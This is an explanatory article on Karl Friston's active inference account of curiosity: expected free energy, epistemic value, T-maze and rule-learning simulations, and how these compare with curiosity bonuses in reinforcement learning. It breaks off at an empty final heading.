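# Karl Friston on curiosity and epistemic value as intrinsic motivation for agents

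## Expected free energy and its two parts

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed with many co-authors over the past two decades. It treats all three as inference. An agent has a probabilistic model of how the world produces what the agent observes, and its beliefs and actions follow from that model. Friston holds that such an agent will be curious without having curiosity built in as a separate drive. It compares courses of action by minimising one quantity, expected free energy. An action scores well if it is likely to lead to outcomes the agent prefers, and also if it is likely to tell the agent something new. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, wrote expected free energy as a sum of these two values, and Friston's later papers build on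 their formula.

The claim answers a long-running objection to the free energy principle, the wider theory to which active inference belongs. On this theory, living things persist by keeping their surprise low over the long run. The objection is that animals should then find a dark, quiet room and stay in it, because hardly anything there would surprise them.

### Surprise and the dark room

An agent's generative model describes how hidden states (facts the agent cannot observe directly) give rise to observations. Surprise here means −ln P(o), the negative natural logarithm of the probability of an observation o under that model, measured in nats. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

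An agent can seldom calculate this number exactly, because it would have to add up every hidden state that might have produced the observation. It can calculate an upper bound, the variational free energy, which Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, express as

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

Q(s) is the agent's current belief about the hidden state s, expressed as a probability distribution, and P(s|o) is the belief it would reach by reasoning perfectly from the observation o. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical and never negative, so F cannot fall below the surprise. The agent can lower F by improving its belief, which is perception, or by acting to obtain observations that are probable under its model.

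Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) addressed the objection directly in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston's group has since replied that surprise is always relative to a model, and that an animal's model includes prior beliefs from evolution and experience, such as the belief that it will not be starving or dehydrated (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*). A dark room makes sensory input predictable, yet being shut in one is very improbable for most animals.

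This reply depends on an unusual step, which is to represent an agent's preferences as probabilities. The agent's prior gives high probability to the outcomes it prefers and low probability to those it dislikes, and the logarithm of that probability plays the role of utility in economics. An agent that "expects" to be fed therefore finds hunger surprising, and acts to make the expectation true.

The psychologists Sun and Firestone objected to this explanation in their 2020 paper *The Dark Room Problem*. They pointed out that hunger in a dark room is itself easy to predict, since it gets worse until the occupant dies. They argued that if people leave because they predict that they will not linger in dark rooms, the explanation is either false, since few people seem to hold such a prediction, or compatible with every possible behaviour. They compared it with B. F. Skinner's claim that people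 talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answered that these predictions are optimistic but constrained. A body keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and that expectation drives foraging. They argue that once a modeller has fixed an organism's structure, niche and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error, and that this can be tested.

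In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) draws a more recent version of the objection from biology. He describes the male funnel-web spider, which can spend decades in its den ambushing prey but must leave it to mate. Staying another day keeps surprise low, but a male that never leaves has no offspring. Corals that release their gametes into the sea never find out whether they chose the right moment. A modeller can account for the spider by giving it a strong preference for mating, although Sun and Firestone complain about this kind of step. The coral is harder to model because preferences in active inference range over observations, and the coral observes nothing afterwards that would show whether its timing was good. The modeller would have to add a preference for releasing at the right moment, and minimising surprise would then not explain why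 that moment is the right one.

The charge of emptiness would be much weaker if agents did something useful that nobody had written into their preferences. Seeking information is the obvious candidate, and Seth, Millidge and colleagues base their reply to Sun and Firestone on it in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that to keep surprise low over a long time, an agent needs to reduce its uncertainty early, so it will leave the room to explore even though its surprise rises for a while. They concede that this may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters.

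### The formula

Planning requires a change to the free energy, because an agent cannot evaluate observations it has not yet made. For each policy, meaning a sequence of actions it might carry out, the agent predicts which states and observations would follow and takes an average over them. In the 2015 form, the expected free energy of a policy π at a given future step is

G(π) = −E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)] − E[ln P(o)]

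E is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under the policy. Q(s|π) is the belief about the hidden state that the agent would hold at that step before observing anything, and Q(s|o,π) is the belief it would hold after observing o. P(o) is the distribution of prior preferences, which differs from Q(o|π), the agent's forecast of what it will observe under the policy. For a policy of several steps, the agent sums G over the steps.

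The average of ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π) is the epistemic value, or expected information gain. It measures how far the observation will move the agent's belief on average. It is zero if the agent already knows the hidden state or if the observation has no bearing on it. The average of ln P(o) is the extrinsic value, which is high when the policy tends to produce preferred outcomes. Both carry a minus sign in G, so minimising G maximises their sum. In an interview quoted by the blog Slate Star Codex, Friston answers the dark room problem by saying that the first thing anyone does on entering a dark room is turn on the light. Doing so has epistemic value even for someone with no preference for light.

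The two values can be added without a conversion factor because both are in nats. In a simulation published in 2017, Friston and his co-authors gave a reward a log preference 3 nats above that of a neutral outcome, which is equivalent to a prior that makes the reward exp(3), or about 20, times as probable. Only differences between log preferences matter, because adding the same amount to all of them shifts every policy's score equally and doesn't change the ranking.

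The same quantity also splits in another way. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of Q(s|o,π) to Q(s|π) equals the ratio of P(o|s), the probability of the observation given the hidden state, to Q(o|π). Putting the second ratio in place of the first and regrouping gives

G(π) = D[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H[P(o|s)]]

The divergence is the risk, which measures how far the agent's predicted outcomes are from its preferred ones. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and its average here is the ambiguity, the uncertainty about what the agent would observe even if it knew the hidden state. Friston and colleagues give a noisy discotheque as an example of an ambiguous place. An agent that minimises risk plus ambiguity behaves the same way as one that maximises epistemic plus extrinsic value, because the two expressions for expected free energy are equal.

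The 2015 formula adds an ambiguity term to its predecessor. In 2013 Schwartenbeck and colleagues scored a policy only by the divergence between the final states it was likely to reach and the desired ones. That divergence breaks down into expected utility and the entropy of the final states, so their agent explored in the sense of keeping many outcomes open. But varied outcomes are not necessarily informative. A fair coin toss that bears on nothing else has 0.69 nats of entropy, yet the agent learns nothing about the hidden state from it. The 2015 formula also counts the coin's randomness as ambiguity, which cancels its contribution to the entropy.

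### Two arms and a cue

Suppose an agent faces two arms, one good and one bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The good arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. The agent can also look at a cue that reveals which arm is good. The agent's relative log preferences are +2 for a reward, −2 for no reward and 0 for seeing the cue, whatever the cue shows.

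Looking at the cue removes all uncertainty about which arm is good, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A payout from an arm also suggests that it is the good one, but not conclusively, because the good arm sometimes fails and the bad one sometimes pays out. The entropy of a 0.9 to 0.1 gamble is 0.33 nats, so the information gain from trying an arm is ln 2 minus 0.33, or 0.37 nats. The arm's extrinsic value is zero, because reward and no reward are equally likely and the preferences for them cancel.

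| Move | Epistemic value | Extrinsic value | Sum (−G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cue: look at the cue | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Before the cue: try either arm | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| After the cue: look again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the cue: good arm | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| After the cue: bad arm | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

So the agent checks the cue first and then goes to the good arm. Its preferences don't favour the cue, which ranks below a reward and has no value on a second look. The cue and the untried arms carry equal risk, so their expected free energies differ only by the 0.33 nats of ambiguity in an arm's payout.

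The order depends on the preferences, though. If the agent were indifferent between getting no reward and seeing the cue, with a log preference of 0 for both, an untried arm would have an extrinsic value of 1 and a total of 1.37. An agent that scored one move at a time would then skip the cue and try an arm.

### Simulations in a T-maze

The 2015 paper illustrated the theory with an agent, such as a rat, in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the centre. Either the left or the right arm holds a reward, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The agent has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it, so the best plan is to read the cue and then collect the reward.

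In 2017 Friston and colleagues ran the same maze for 32 trials. The correct arm gave a reward 98 per cent of the time, and the log preferences were 3 for a reward and −3 for its absence. The agent knew how the maze worked but not where the reward was, and it could learn from one trial to the next. After the first couple of trials the reward stayed on the same side. For the first 20 trials the agent went to the cue before the reward. Later it became confident enough to go straight to the rewarded arm, which also gave it two time steps with the reward instead of one. It stopped visiting the cue because the cue no longer gave it new information, without anyone having to set a schedule for reducing exploration.

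An agent can also get information from its own memory. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, applied the formula to a habit of rats, which sometimes stop at a junction and look both ways before choosing. Their simulated agent could pause to recall where it had found the reward before. Recall gave the right answer with a probability of 0.85 and carried a small penalty, a log preference of −0.1. When the reward is equally likely to be on either side, a signal that reliable is worth about 0.27 nats, which more than offsets the penalty. As the agent became familiar with the maze, the expected gain shrank and it stopped pausing. Rats also stop pausing as they learn a maze, and start again when the rewards move. The match is qualitative, and Pezzulo and colleagues built the model with this pattern in mind.

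A sharper test is to remove one part of the formula at a time. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) shows that without preferences, expected free energy reduces to a criterion from the statistics of experimental design, which is to choose the experiment expected to provide the most information. Without the information term, it reduces to maximising expected utility. Sajid and colleagues ran both kinds of agent, and one that minimised expected free energy, through 50 trials of the maze. The log preferences were 6 and −6, and none of the agents could learn between trials.

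The agent that minimised expected free energy read the cue and then went for the cheese in every trial. The agent that only sought information also went to the cue, but then either stayed there or returned to the centre, because the cheese offered no further information. The agent that only maximised utility had no preference between the cue and the centre on its first move. If it picked the cue, it went on to the correct arm, and otherwise it had to guess. Sajid and colleagues also scored the agents, without influencing their choices, giving 5 points for reaching the cheese by way of the cue, 10 for going directly to the correct arm and −10 for going to the wrong one. Only the agent with both terms did consistently well.

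This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the combined formula. The agents chose among ten fixed pairs of moves, such as "cue, then left". From the starting point, such a pair has an expected utility of zero, because the cheese is as likely to be on the right. A utility maximiser that plans to choose its second move after reading the cue can expect 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6, or 5.76, from going to the cue first and zero from guessing, so it reads the cue without an epistemic term. Decision theorists have long called this gain the value of information. The simulations show that the epistemic term leads an agent to useful information when it does not plan this way, but not that maximising utility makes an agent ignore information. This bears on the 2015 paper's larger claim that expected free energy resolves the dilemma between exploring and exploiting.

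### Confidence, dopamine and the cost of thinking

In the full model, the agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to exp(−γG), so it does not always take the policy with the best score. The precision, γ, expresses how confident the agent is in its policies. In the two-arm example, a precision of 1 gives the agent only a 41 per cent chance of choosing the cue on its first move, with the rest divided between the arms. A precision of 4 raises that chance to 65 per cent. Many models of choice contain a similar parameter, which researchers fit to behaviour. Friston's agents instead infer their precision, which rises when new observations favour policies with a lower expected free energy than the agent expected.

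Friston and his co-authors propose that the neurotransmitter dopamine encodes this confidence. In the 2017 simulations, the change in precision behaved much like the dopamine signals recorded in conditioning experiments. A burst first accompanied the reward, and as the agent learned, a burst appeared at the cue that predicted it. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports that a model of this kind predicted responses in a dopamine-rich brain region while people made decisions. That supports a link between dopamine and confidence, but it is weaker evidence for the epistemic term, since an agent could have a precision parameter without valuing information.

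The information terms may not describe curiosity at all. In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, a commentary on the 2015 paper, Ortega and Braun (2015) accept that such terms can act as epistemic values or exploration bonuses under certain conditions. They also offer a second reading from the theory of bounded rationality, which studies decision-makers with limited resources. On that reading, the terms represent the computation needed to process information. A decision-maker starts from some default behaviour and needs more computation the further it departs from it. A Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure this departure just as it can measure a change of belief. An agent with no interest in learning might then keep its behaviour varied because settling on one precise plan takes a lot of computation. This reading fits most naturally where a divergence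 counts against a policy, as risk does. It fits the expected information gain less well, because the agent in the two-arm example actively seeks information.

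## Curiosity about states, parameters and rules

The 2015 formula deals with only one kind of ignorance. The simulated rat knew how its maze worked and had only to find the reward. An animal in unfamiliar surroundings would also have to learn how they work. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, illustrate the difference with a cup of tea. A person may wonder whether there is milk in it, which is a hidden state, or what milky tea tastes like, which depends on the model's parameters, the probabilities that link states to outcomes. Someone new to tea might not know whether the taste depends on the milk or on the pot, which is a question about the structure of the model.

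Friston and his co-authors express curiosity about each of these as an expected information gain. They call the gain about hidden states salience and the gain about parameters novelty. A novel situation, as Kaplan and Friston (2018) explain in *Planning and navigation as active inference*, is attractive because it lets the agent find out what would happen "if I did that". If A stands for the table of probabilities of each outcome in each state, the expected free energy of a policy at one future step becomes

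G(π) = −E[ln Q(A|s,o,π) − ln Q(A)] − E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)] − E[ln P(o)]

The first average is the novelty, which measures how much the agent's belief about A would change if it saw outcome o in state s. The second is the salience, which is the same quantity as the 2015 paper's epistemic value, and the third is the extrinsic value.

### Learning by counting

The agent learns A by counting how often each outcome has occurred in each state. It estimates the probability of an outcome in a given state by dividing that outcome's count by the total for the state. It starts with small prior counts and adds one to the relevant count after each observation. If it isn't sure which state it was in, it splits that one among the possible states in proportion to how probable it believes each to be.

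The larger the counts, the more certain the agent is. An agent with counts of 1 and 1 for two outcomes gives each a probability of one half, as does an agent with counts of 50 and 50. One more observation of either outcome raises the first agent's estimate for that outcome to 0.67, but the second agent's only to 0.505.

Novelty falls as the counts grow. With two possible outcomes and a total count of n, the novelty of the next observation is about 1/(2n) nats, which is 0.05 nats at a count of 10 and 0.005 at 100. The agent is therefore drawn to whatever it has rarely tried.

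Novelty can also give value to a coin toss if the agent does not already know that the coin is fair. If the agent has no idea how the coin is weighted, with prior counts of 1 and 1, the first toss is worth 0.19 nats because the result is evidence about the weighting. The toss has 0.69 nats of entropy in total, and the other 0.5 is noise. An unpredictable option is therefore attractive only while the agent is still learning the probabilities of its outcomes.

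### The two kinds of curiosity in simulation

Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested salience and novelty separately in a maze with a safe arm, which always gave a small reward, and a risky arm, which gave either a large reward or nothing. The agent had to learn the probability of the large reward. The log preferences were 2 for the small reward, 4 for the large one and −2 for nothing. If the risky arm gives the large reward half the time, its extrinsic value is 1 and the safe arm is better. If it does so three times in four, its extrinsic value is 2.5 and the risky arm is better.

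An agent with the novelty term began with the risky arm in both cases. It switched to the safe arm after about ten trials when the true probability was 50 per cent, but mostly stayed with the risky arm when it was 75 per cent. An agent without the term started from an even guess, which made the risky arm look worse than the safe one and gave the agent no reason to try it. This agent could discover that the risky arm was good only by occasionally choosing at random.

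In another version of the task, the risky arm gave a reward with a probability of either 75 or 25 per cent, and the agent could check a cue to find out which. When the probability changed at random from trial to trial, an agent with the salience term checked the cue before every choice. When the probability stayed the same, the agent stopped checking after about a third of the trials.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues then compared three agents, one driven only by novelty, one driven only by salience and one that explored at random, in 100 simulated experiments of 32 trials each. When there was no cue and the risky arm paid out 85 per cent of the time, the novelty agent earned the most. The salience agent never left the safe arm, because the maze had no hidden state to learn about. Staying there worked well when the risky arm paid out only 15 per cent of the time, and the novelty agent then had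 no advantage. With a cue and odds that changed on every trial, the salience agent did much better than the others, since nothing the novelty agent learned on one trial helped it on the next. When the odds were stable, both did well, and better than the random explorer.

Adding the terms together also implies that a piece of information should be worth the same to an animal however large the reward at stake. Animals seem to value information they cannot use. Pigeons, for instance, will choose an option that gives two food pellets on average over one that always gives three, if the first option comes with an early signal of how many pellets are coming. But Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys valued such advance information more when more water was at stake, which contradicts simple addition. Schwartenbeck and colleagues could reproduce this result only by making the agent's precision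 rise with the size of the reward. They also acknowledge that people value information more when they have longer to use it, which their model does not predict.

### Insight as model reduction

Learning a rule by counting is slow because it treats every combination of circumstances as a separate case. In *Active Inference, Curiosity and Insight*, Friston, Lin and colleagues (2017) wanted to explain how people reach an understanding from a handful of observations. Their simulated agent saw three coloured circles on each trial, chose where to look, answered with a colour and learned whether it was right. The rule might be that if the top circle is red, the correct answer is the colour of the left circle. Novelty led the agent to try combinations it had not tried before. It then looked for a simpler model that would explain its results.

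The method for this is Bayesian model reduction. Comparing two models normally means fitting both to the data. Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018), in *Bayesian model reduction*, show that one fit is enough if the simpler model differs from the full one only in its prior beliefs about the parameters, for instance because it fixes some of them at zero. When they write Bayes' rule for both models and divide one equation by the other, the probability of the data given the parameters cancels out. This leaves

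ln P̃(y) − ln P(y) = ln E[P̃(θ) / P(θ)]

Here y is the data, θ the parameters, P(θ) the full model's prior and P̃(θ) the simpler model's prior. The average is over the belief about θ that the agent has already formed under the full model. The left-hand side is the difference between the two models' log evidence, which is the log probability of the data under each model.

Suppose an agent starts with no idea how often a certain answer is correct, then finds it correct four times out of four. The full model, which allows any probability from 0 to 1, gives this result a probability of 1/5, while a simpler model in which the answer is always correct gives it a probability of 1. The evidence therefore favours the simpler model by a factor of 5, or 1.6 nats, though a single wrong answer would have ruled it out.

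The calculation needs no new observations, so an agent can do it while resting. Friston and his co-authors compare it to sleep, when the brain is thought to weaken many of the connections it strengthened during the day. *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* describes how a resting brain might replay its experience and discard parameters it does not need. In the rule-learning simulations, the agent simplified its model after each trial, which made learning more efficient and, according to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), kept it from becoming overconfident. The simulations do not test the analogy with sleep against recordings from sleeping brains.

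The 2017 paper also uses the sudden switch to a simpler model to explain "aha" moments. Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026), in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, compared this idea with data from people solving a card-sorting puzzle. The solver must match a card to one of four others, and the hidden rule is to pick the one that has nothing in common with it. Thirty simulated agents that could reduce their models found the rule sooner, on average, than thirty that could not, and their confidence rose more abruptly. A few of them became convinced of a wrong rule and took a long time to recover.

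People who reported an insight started their final run of correct answers after a median of about 55 trials, compared with 38 for the agents. At that point, the uncertainty in their choices fell by similar amounts, 1.22 bits for the people and 1.43 for the agents. This similarity only weakly supports the theory, because the agents are built to adopt a simpler model when the evidence for it passes a threshold, so a jump in confidence should be expected. Doulfoukar and colleagues also deliberately slowed the agents' learning, because at the standard rate the agents would have worked out the rule from their first correct answer.

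### Choosing experiments to find a rule

Model reduction helps an agent to interpret the evidence it has, but not to decide what evidence to collect. In December 2025 Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, added a third information gain to expected free energy for this purpose:

E[ln Q(m|A,s,o,π) − ln Q(m|A,s,π)]

Here m is a candidate rule. To evaluate an action, the agent adds the expected outcomes to its counts, rescores every rule by model reduction and calculates how far its belief about the rules would shift. The shift is large when the remaining rules predict different outcomes for the action. Such an action is like an experiment that a scientist chooses because it could distinguish between two hypotheses.

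They tested this on a version of the 2017 task with three balls, each red, green or blue. The agent can look at only one ball at a time, and has five moves per trial to look around and choose colours. The correct choice is green if the centre ball is green, the colour of the left ball if the centre ball is red, and the colour of the right ball if the centre ball is blue. The log preferences are 2 for a correct choice, −6 for an incorrect one and 0 for no feedback.

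The agent does not know this rule, but it has a list of 81 candidates. In each, the colour of one ball determines which ball's colour is the right answer. Any of the three balls could play this role, and there are 27 ways to assign a position to each of its three colours. Some of the 81 are duplicates, since "always choose the colour on the left" appears once for each ball.

At first the agent has no preference between correct and incorrect feedback. It looks at all the balls, tries out different colours, and learns from its mistakes as well as its successes. It commits to a rule when the log odds of that rule against all the others combined exceed 16 nats, or about nine million to one. It then uses the rule in place of what it had learned by counting. In the game that Friston and colleagues describe in detail, this happened on trial 18. From then on the agent made three or four correct choices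 per trial and no incorrect ones.

They ran 64 games with all three kinds of curiosity, then repeated them with some of the information terms removed. The score is the number of correct choices minus the number of incorrect ones.

| Curious about | Mean trials to find the rule | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| States, parameters and rules | 19.4 | 150 |
| States only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| Nothing | About half the games never found it | 51 |

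Curiosity clearly helped, but most of the benefit may not come from the new term for curiosity about rules. In the version published in *Nature Communications*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) also removed this term on its own, and the agent failed to find the rule in only two more games. They found that curiosity about parameters is enough to eliminate many of the rules, and that curiosity about rules matters mainly towards the end, when a few equally plausible rules remain.

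In one of the 64 games, the agent committed to a wrong rule on trial six. Friston and colleagues treat this as an occasional case of jumping to conclusions, and suggest using the task to study schizophrenia, in which people tend to do the same. The mistake also casts doubt on how the agent weighs evidence, because it would be extraordinarily unlikely in 64 games if the agent's odds of nine million to one were accurate. The agent scores the rules from its counts afterwards, rather than keeping a running belief about them as it learns. Friston and colleagues describe this scoring as an approximation, and the early mistake suggests that it can make the agent much too confident.

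It is also hard to tell whether 19.4 trials is fast. The correct answer on any trial is one of three colours, so a trial can at best cut the list of possible rules to a third, and finding one rule among 81 would take about four ideal trials. Randomly chosen colours make the task harder than that, because balls of the same colour give less information. The study does not include a comparison with an agent that crosses off each rule the feedback contradicts, which would be useful.

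The agent also had the advantage of already knowing everything about the game except the rule, including how its eye movements worked and that the balls would not change colour during a trial. Requiring only that each situation lead to a definite outcome would have left 2 to the power of 432 possible rules. Friston and colleagues cut these to 81 by assuming that the rule had a certain symmetry, and they accept that such assumptions could exclude the true rule. They took inspiration from ARC-AGI-3, a challenge in which an AI system has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games, and they say that their method addresses only a small part of it.

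The change from exploring to exploiting was partly built in as well. The agent's preferences took effect only after it had committed to a rule, when it also began to plan two moves ahead instead of one. It therefore never had to decide whether another experiment was worth risking the 6-nat penalty for an incorrect answer. The simulations show that the information terms help an agent find a rule when it has nothing else to pursue.

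The agent with the lowest score, 51, had neither preferences nor curiosity, so it had no reason to choose one action over another. It acted at random until it found the rule, if it ever did. Every agent in the study was a version of the same active inference agent, and none used reinforcement learning.

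## How this differs from curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent usually learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. It cannot improve until it has found some reward, and where rewards are rare, an agent acting at random may take far too long to find one. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gives the example of a robot that must push a joystick to steer a toy crane, which can move a ball. Most random arm movements miss the joystick, so a robot that receives a reward only when the ball moves has almost nothing to learn from.

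Researchers often deal with this by adding an exploration bonus, b, to the reward, r. The agent then learns to maximise r + ηb, where η is a weight that the designer chooses.

### Exploration bonuses

Designers have tried many quantities as the bonus. These are simple forms of four common ones:

| The agent earns a bonus for | Formula for b |
|---|---|
| Visiting rare states | 1/√N(s) |
| Prediction error | −ln P(o\|h) |
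| Learning progress | ln P_new(o) − ln P_old(o) |
| Information gain | D[Q(θ\|h,o) ‖ Q(θ\|h)] |

N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and h is its history of actions and observations so far. P(o|h) is the probability its model gave to observation o before the agent observed it. P_old and P_new are the probabilities of o before and after the model learns from o, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Many programs use the squared prediction error instead of −ln P(o|h).

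The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress in the early 1990s. In an experiment Oudeyer describes, a robot set its own goals and practised the ones it was improving at fastest. It began by moving its hand, which led it to a joystick, then a crane, and within a few hours a ball.

Prediction error and information gain are closely related. By Bayes' rule,

−ln P(o|h) = D[Q(θ|h,o) ‖ Q(θ|h)] + E[−ln P(o|θ)]

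where the average is over the agent's updated belief about θ. The surprise at an observation is therefore the information gained from it plus a remainder, which is the surprise the agent would still feel on average after learning from it. A bonus for prediction error includes that remainder. Learning progress leaves most of it out, so it behaves much like information gain.

Epistemic value is the information an agent expects to gain, so it differs from a bonus for information gain mainly in timing. A reinforcement learning agent typically receives the bonus after an observation and has to learn from experience which actions tend to produce it. An active inference agent calculates the expected gain before it acts, so it can go to an informative cue on its first trial, provided its model already treats the cue as informative.

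Active inference also has no weight η on information, which Friston and his co-authors present as an advantage in *Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2021). But a designer still sets the balance by choosing the log preferences. Doubling them all has exactly the same effect on the ranking of policies as halving the weight on information. Friston and his co-authors accept that the precision of the agent's priors plays a role like that of η. In a footnote, they add that the free energy of future observations could be defined differently, and that one alternative drops the ambiguity term and produces agents that do not seek information. They keep the term because active inference is about curious agents, so curiosity is one of their reasons for choosing expected free energy as well as a consequence of it.

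### A screen of random noise

Imagine a screen that turns black or white at every step with equal probability. An agent that starts with counts of 1 and 1 for the two colours watches it. Its average bonus, with the last three in nats, is roughly as follows:

| Bonus | First flicker | Hundredth flicker | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare states | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
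| Learning progress | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0 |

A screen that flickers black or white at random, with equal probability, is never predictable, so an agent with a bonus for prediction error can earn 0.69 nats per step indefinitely by watching it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) quotes Schmidhuber's warning that such bonuses can fail when large errors "do not imply expected prediction progress". The bonus for rare states fades only if the agent counts every image on the screen as the same state. A hundred black or white pixels can form 2^100 images, so an agent that counted each image separately would almost never see the same one twice.

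The information gain in the table is novelty, which seems to solve the problem because it fades as the agent learns the odds. Salience, the information gain about hidden states, may not solve it, because salience depends on how the agent's model represents the flicker.

In one model, the only hidden state is that the screen is on, and black and white are equally probable observations of it. The 0.69 nats then count as ambiguity, and the salience is zero. In another model, the screen's colour is itself a hidden state that changes at random at every step. Each look takes the agent from even odds to certainty about the colour, a gain of 0.69 nats, but by the next step it is uncertain again. The salience therefore stays at 0.69 nats indefinitely, as the prediction error did. Both models assign the same probabilities to the images, so the agent cannot find out which is right by watching the screen.

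Forbidding hidden states that change at random would not help either. When the reward in the T-maze moves at random between trials, the cue reveals a state of this kind, and the agent is right to check it every time. The cue is useful and the screen is not, but epistemic value does not measure usefulness. An agent with preferences can still leave the screen, but only for something worth more than 0.69 nats per step.

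An agent can gain only a limited amount of information about something fixed. In the three-ball game, for example, there are 81 possible rules, so the agent can expect to gain at most ln 81, or about 4.4 nats, of information about which one is true. This limit doesn't apply to a hidden state that keeps changing.

Tinker and colleagues compared the two kinds of curiosity in simulated mazes. They gave some neural-network agents a bonus for prediction error and others a bonus for the change in their beliefs about hidden variables, a measure derived from the free energy principle. Random noise hindered the first group, but the second was resilient to it. The networks learned their own hidden variables, so the second group was resilient only as long as those variables did not track the noise, which the formula does not guarantee. They also weighted their measure by a factor η and added it to the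 reward, like any other exploration bonus.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, approach the problem through usefulness. They define the value of information as the increase in the reward that an optimal agent can expect because of what it has learned. By this definition, watching the screen is worth nothing if the images have no bearing on any reward. This value is usually too hard to calculate, so they suggest a safer form of bonus,

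b = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where φ scores the agent's history before and after a step and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. For curiosity, φ could be the best accuracy that the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. Watching noise cannot keep raising that score. They proved that if φ has an upper limit and never falls, the bonus eventually stops misleading the agent, in the sense that the best policy with the bonus is also nearly the best without it. Ordinary information gain about a fixed unknown already has this form when γ is 1, with φ as the agent's certainty.

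### Whether an agent can learn to be curious

Friston's case against reinforcement learning goes beyond which curiosity bonus it uses. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston and colleagues assert that "one cannot learn to be curious". They reason that the information an agent expects from an action depends on its current beliefs, which change as it learns, so the same observation should lead to different actions at different times. A fixed mapping from observations to actions, which is what they take conventional methods to learn, therefore cannot produce curious behaviour.

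In the T-maze, for example, a rat in the centre should visit the cue if it does not know where the reward is. Once it has seen the cue and returned to the centre, it should go to the reward, although the centre looks the same as before. A rule based only on the current view would send the rat back to the cue every time.

This objection is sound for agents without memory, but a reinforcement learning agent can take its whole history as input, or a belief that summarises it. Given a prior and a model, Bayes' rule determines one belief for each history, and that belief determines the expected free energy of each action. The rule for choosing an action from the history can therefore stay fixed while the belief changes with learning.

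Researchers have studied agents of this kind since the 1950s. A Bayes-adaptive agent treats its situation and history together as its state, and plans to maximise reward, taking into account what it will learn along the way. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a sure reward of 21, or lose 5 by visiting a nearby bush, which has a one in ten chance of being a better source of food. If the caterpillar cares enough about the future, the optimal policy is to check the bush even without any bonus for information, because it can stay if the food is better and otherwise return to the weed permanently.

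Recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, can learn to use their history in this way. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell trained one on a long series of games with two arms, where one arm paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. In each game the network had ten pulls to find and use the better arm. Trained on reward alone, it gradually learned to stop switching arms unnecessarily. This shows that a fixed network can learn to act on what it has found out, but it's a weak test of curiosity. Because one arm is always good and the other bad, pulling either arm is equally informative, so the network never has to give up reward for information.

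An active inference agent can calculate expected free energy in advance and then act without further planning. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) did this calculation in a small grid world, for every action and every combination of the agent's position, energy and belief. Rounding beliefs to the nearest tenth kept the number of combinations below 100,000. A network could learn such a table. The table would be unmanageably large for an agent that also had to learn its model's parameters, but this practical difficulty does not make learned curiosity impossible.

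Sajid, Ball and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that curiosity, as active inference defines it, "can emerge in reinforcement learning" when the agent works with beliefs about hidden states. The one difference they maintained is that when there is no reward, maximising reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one action to another, whereas an active inference agent will still try to improve its model of the world.

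That is true of an agent whose only goal is immediate reward, but a trained agent may also keep exploratory habits that worked well in training. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of news reports, describes an experiment on how a machine could learn without demonstrations or rewards. Copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours on a simulated island. Some explored the island's limits and set themselves goals, such as climbing to its highest point. One discovered how to make new blocks and arranged them into drawings. The researchers judged this behavior by criteria for play rather than by how much the agents learned, so it is only suggestive evidence of learned curiosity.

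### Comparisons without rewards

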